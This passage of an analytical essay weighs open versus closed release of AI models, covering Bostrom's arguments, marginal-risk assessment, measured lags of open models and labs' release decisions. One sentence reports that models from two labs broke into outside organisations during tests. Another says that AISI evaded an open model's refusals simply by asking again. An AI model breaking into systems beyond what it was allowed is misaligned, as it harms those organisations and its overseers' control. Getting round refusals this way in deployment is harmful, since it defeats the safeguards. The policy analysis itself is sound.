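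In the medium term, if a law or custom forced every lab to publish, firms might invest less in research because they couldn't profit from it. A single lab that chose to publish would have little effect on that investment and would probably speed up progress. Bostrom also noted a selfish reason to publish, the one Sutskever gave in brackets. The best young researchers want to show what they can do, so they prefer employers who let them.

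For the long term, Bostrom considered two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever has a powerful AI uses it for the common good.

He thought openness would hurt control mainly by making the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ only in their compute and data. Suppose a safety mechanism takes another six months to build after the rest of the system works. A lab with a long lead can spend those months, but a lab in a close race would lose its lead to someone less careful if it did. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

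Openness helps more with the political problem, because it makes it harder for a small group to take all the benefits. Musk hoped that if everyone had AI, nobody could dominate with it. Bostrom was sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. Labs that build on the same published code may produce systems with the same flaw, which could then fail together. He also argued that who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. If hardware is the bottleneck, openness about algorithms favours the governments and companies that can afford the most chips. If the last missing piece is an idea, openness favours whichever small team combines that idea with what is already published. Labs now spend so much on compute that hardware seems to be the bottleneck, at least for now, so publishing methods might spread power less widely than OpenAI's founders hoped.

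Bostrom also considered Sutskever's plan of starting open and closing later. He saw little harm in early openness, since anything a lab published long before AGI would have spread by the time it mattered. But a lab that keeps the right to close can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to be open. OpenAI has had this problem ever since, because outsiders can't check a promise about the future like "everyone should benefit" the way they can check whether a file is available to download.

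His paper is carefully reasoned but has almost no measurements, and he called its conclusions tentative. He thought losing the option to pause was especially important, and a lab can check that argument against the actual gap between models.

### Scrutiny and the spread of power

The best argument for openness about safety also comes from Bostrom. Developers get constant feedback on what their system can do but far less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety than about its capability. Outsiders have less reason to be optimistic about its safety.

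Access to a model's weights allows research that a chat window doesn't. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, repeat an experiment even after the developer stops offering the model, and do work that a company's filters would block, such as simulating abusive behavior online. Kapoor and colleagues add that weights are often not enough. To find out whether test questions were in a model's training data, for example, researchers need information about that data, which developers of open models often don't disclose.

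They also argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say, which is a lot of power if people increasingly get their information from such models. Others can change an open model to suit their own judgement. Open weights may also increase competition among businesses that build products on models, though they do little about concentration among chip makers.

OpenAI's founders quarreled over the concentration of power. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship", and that the control he wanted could make him the dictator. Alexander thought such fears didn't justify the risk of openness. He argued that governments can break up monopolies, and that even a world run by Google's founder would be better than human extinction. His argument depends on how likely extinction is, but he gave no estimate.

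*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on the same side as Alexander, argues that OpenAI's published results made it easier for unknown groups to compete with DeepMind, and that some of them might care less about safety. The worry is fair, but it assumes that the leading labs are the careful ones. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. A lab that keeps its methods from Dr Amoral can still behave as he would, and secrecy makes that harder for anyone to notice.

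Labs can also give some outsiders access without publishing everything. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) looks at other ways to achieve the aims of open-sourcing. Anthropic gave METR this kind of access to its internal data, though Anthropic's redactions limited what the public could learn.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

People often argue about open models by listing what criminals could do with them. Kapoor and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison, because criminals already have search engines, editing software and other models. What matters is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway. They propose six steps for estimating it:

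- name the threat and say who would carry it out, and with what resources
- estimate how much of this harm happens without open models
- describe the defences that already exist
- look for evidence that open models add to the harm
- ask how easily people could build new defences
- state the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse, and judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for making fake sexual images. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, nobody had shown that open models helped them much, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. But open models made fake sexual images far easier to produce than Photoshop had, and no plausible defence could remove the models from circulation. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out parts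 of the analysis. Those six hadn't established an added risk, though this didn't show they were wrong.

The method is useful partly because it shows when a conclusion is out of date. The low estimate for software flaws, made in February 2024, was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep the better tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't shift dramatically. After the jumps in hacking skill that AISI measured in 2026, a lab would need to redo the estimate.

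The method also has a weakness when capability keeps growing. Suppose five labs in turn each release a model 10% more dangerous than the best one already available. Each can truthfully say it added only a little, yet the last model is 61% more dangerous than the one they started from. A lab that applied the method carefully would also have to ask how its release affected the next release.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the harm of withholding it, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Alexander worried about a danger of that kind. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis because they considered the scenarios speculative.

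### How far open models trail

Epoch AI and AISI have both measured the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones.

| Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same, on a stricter test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
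| Hacking skills (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. Its standard was lenient. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. The lag was four months by this standard and six months when Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright.

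The difference in scores suggests a slightly longer lag. Open models trailed by eight points on average (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months of progress at the leading models' recent rate of 14 points a year.

Even six or seven months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. It also can't count the models that closed labs haven't released. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that these comparisons run every model in the same simple set-up instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use, so the results may not reflect what customers get.

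AISI's estimate covers only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from that February. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier, so its lag on that test was longer than AISI's headline range. The networks had no active defenders, so all the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-protected company.

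The open models' safeguards did little to stop AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. The open models were also cheaper. A long run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI warned that its result didn't show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that this could take longer. They tested the open model Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and mentions distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. A distilled model may match the original on familiar tasks but not on the hardest ones.

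Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing. Interconnects estimates that it has been three to seven months on Epoch's index since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. So the general gap hasn't changed much since then, while the hacking gap narrowed and may have widened again among the most capable models.

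### What a few months are worth

A short lag weakens the case for secrecy. If similar weights will be available in half a year whatever a lab does, keeping its own weights closed prevents at most half a year of misuse, and the lab gives up outside research and goodwill.

But open models lag partly because the leading labs are closed. If those labs published their weights on the day of release, open models wouldn't trail at all. AISI regards the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model with the same skills. Four months is enough for a browser company to fix its worst bugs, but it is short for a hospital that replaces its software every ten years.

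The same lag in months also leaves a larger gap in capability when capability grows faster. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, as AISI estimates, open models that trail closed ones by four months manage tasks about half as long, and those that trail by seven months manage tasks about a third as long.

The lag weakens Bostrom's hope that a leader could pause. In his example, the safety work takes six months. If a lab stopped for that long, free models could nearly catch up with it, and its closed competitors would have passed it much earlier. Secrecy at one lab doesn't give it enough time to pause that long. It would need an agreement with the other labs, as Amodei proposed in September, or a much longer lead than any lab now has.

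A lead of a few months can be very valuable commercially. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. If a free model had matched each of them on the day of its release, Anthropic could not have charged nearly as much. A lab therefore has a strong financial reason to keep its best weights secret for about as long as the safety argument would justify, which makes it hard to judge the lab's motives from its behaviour.

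### What labs released and why

OpenAI first put safety ahead of openness with GPT-2. In February 2019 it described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did find that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

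The full GPT-2 model therefore added little risk to what was already public. OpenAI could hardly have known this in February 2019, and it released the model in stages partly to find out. Withholding the model also didn't delay others for long. In August, two Brown University graduates published a copy of about the same size, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 of computing. Critics have since cited GPT-2 as a false alarm, but it shows only that language models weren't yet that dangerous in 2019.

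By 2022, OpenAI's leaders were treating openness as a way to compete. Stability AI had become prominent by giving away its image generator, Stable Diffusion. On 1 October, Altman wrote to the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on home computers, before Stability or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the email after it appeared as evidence in Musk v. Altman. TechYes reports that Sutskever worried in texts from the same year that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show".

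The passage Willison quotes from the email doesn't mention safety, though the board may have discussed it elsewhere. The email shows that an open release isn't necessarily generous. A company with a better model in reserve can give away an old one to take customers and investors from a competitor that has nothing better.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, and cited both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to become more important as models improved. In his email seven years earlier, he had given safety as the reason to become less open. He also told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so freely. The secrecy about size and hardware is easier to explain as protection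 from rivals, since knowing a model's size would be of little use to a terrorist.

In Musk's lawsuit, the 2016 email became evidence about what OpenAI had promised. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury no record showed a promise to open-source everything. Savitt asked Musk about his "Yup" and whether his own company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced Grok models. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman said OpenAI had publicly removed the words "open source" from its founding certificate in 2022, the year he emailed the board. The jury sided with OpenAI on the legal claim, but its verdict has no bearing on whether OpenAI was right to become less open.

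OpenAI released open weights again in August 2025. Its gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5, which came out two days later and stayed closed, scored 150. At the recent pace of progress, the open model was about eight months behind. It also scored below two Chinese open models already available, DeepSeek's R1 (142.2) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (145.8), although the margins of error overlap. Before the release, OpenAI had trained gpt-oss further, as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. It reported that the result was still weaker than its closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do. This evaluation is close to the test that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. The model OpenAI gave away also competed much more with other companies' free products than with its own paid ones.

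Meta made a larger change. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta could give away its Llama models because it didn't sell access to AI, and that he didn't want to depend on a rival's closed system. A year later he wrote that safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Epoch scored it at 155.1, close to the best closed models, and scored Kimi K2.6, an open model released the same month, at 151.6. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers to open models.

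Meta's choices are consistent with both a safety motive and a commercial one. Releasing Muse Spark's weights would have made the best open models more capable, so it would have added more risk than releasing Llama's did. Keeping the weights private was also worth more to Meta now that it had a model good enough to sell. Releasing Llama had cost Meta little in lost sales, so it is weak evidence that Meta supported openness on principle.

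Labs that are catching up have more to gain from openness. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the advantage from closed models was temporary, and that his company lost nothing by publishing and earned respect among researchers. This is the same as Sutskever's argument about recruitment. The French company Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, with open weights in September 2023. Five months later, it offered the stronger Mistral Large only through a paid service. It became less open when it had a product to sell, well before its models were especially dangerous.

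Safety motives are easier to see when secrecy costs a lab money. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a model and turned away customers who would have paid. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it can find and exploit flaws in software. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

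The sacrifice was probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic was short of chips that spring, so it couldn't have served everyone who wanted Mythos Preview. Limited access also stops competitors from collecting a model's best answers and training on them, which may partly explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far in hacking. Still, a business wouldn't normally withhold its new product's most impressive feature from most buyers. These two decisions are the clearest evidence here that fear of misuse changed what a lab did.

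### Which kinds of openness the trend affects

Growing capability gives a lab a strong reason to be careful about releasing the weights of its most capable models. The lab can't recall weights once they are released, and users can remove the safeguards. Each new model may also have a dangerous skill that the last one lacked. The reason is weaker for published methods, because a rival needs a great deal of compute to use them. But a published method can't be recalled either, and Chinchilla's findings on model size and data probably helped every lab that had the compute to apply them.

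Access through a lab's own servers is different because the lab can withdraw it. For this kind of access, growing capability is a reason to test models before release, watch for misuse and give defenders a head start, but not to keep useful models from the public indefinitely.

Growing capability is mostly a reason for a lab to share more about what its models can do. If capability grows quickly, governments, hospitals and software companies need more warning, and they can use a few months to prepare only if someone tells them what is coming. Bostrom considered this kind of openness mixed, since news of progress may also spur competitors. But the leading labs now watch one another so closely that the public probably learns more from a published test result than a rival does.

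Growing capability doesn't justify secrecy about safety techniques either. Bostrom thought a lab should share them unless doing so revealed too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. The danger of a lab's models may justify withholding their weights, but it doesn't justify hiding an accident, a contract or a change in safety policy.

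The added risk of releasing a particular model usually falls over time, because better free models keep appearing. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch's index, and by April 2026 anyone could download a model that scored 152. If OpenAI published GPT-4's weights now, criminals could do almost nothing they can't already do, and historians and safety researchers could study one of the most important models of the decade.
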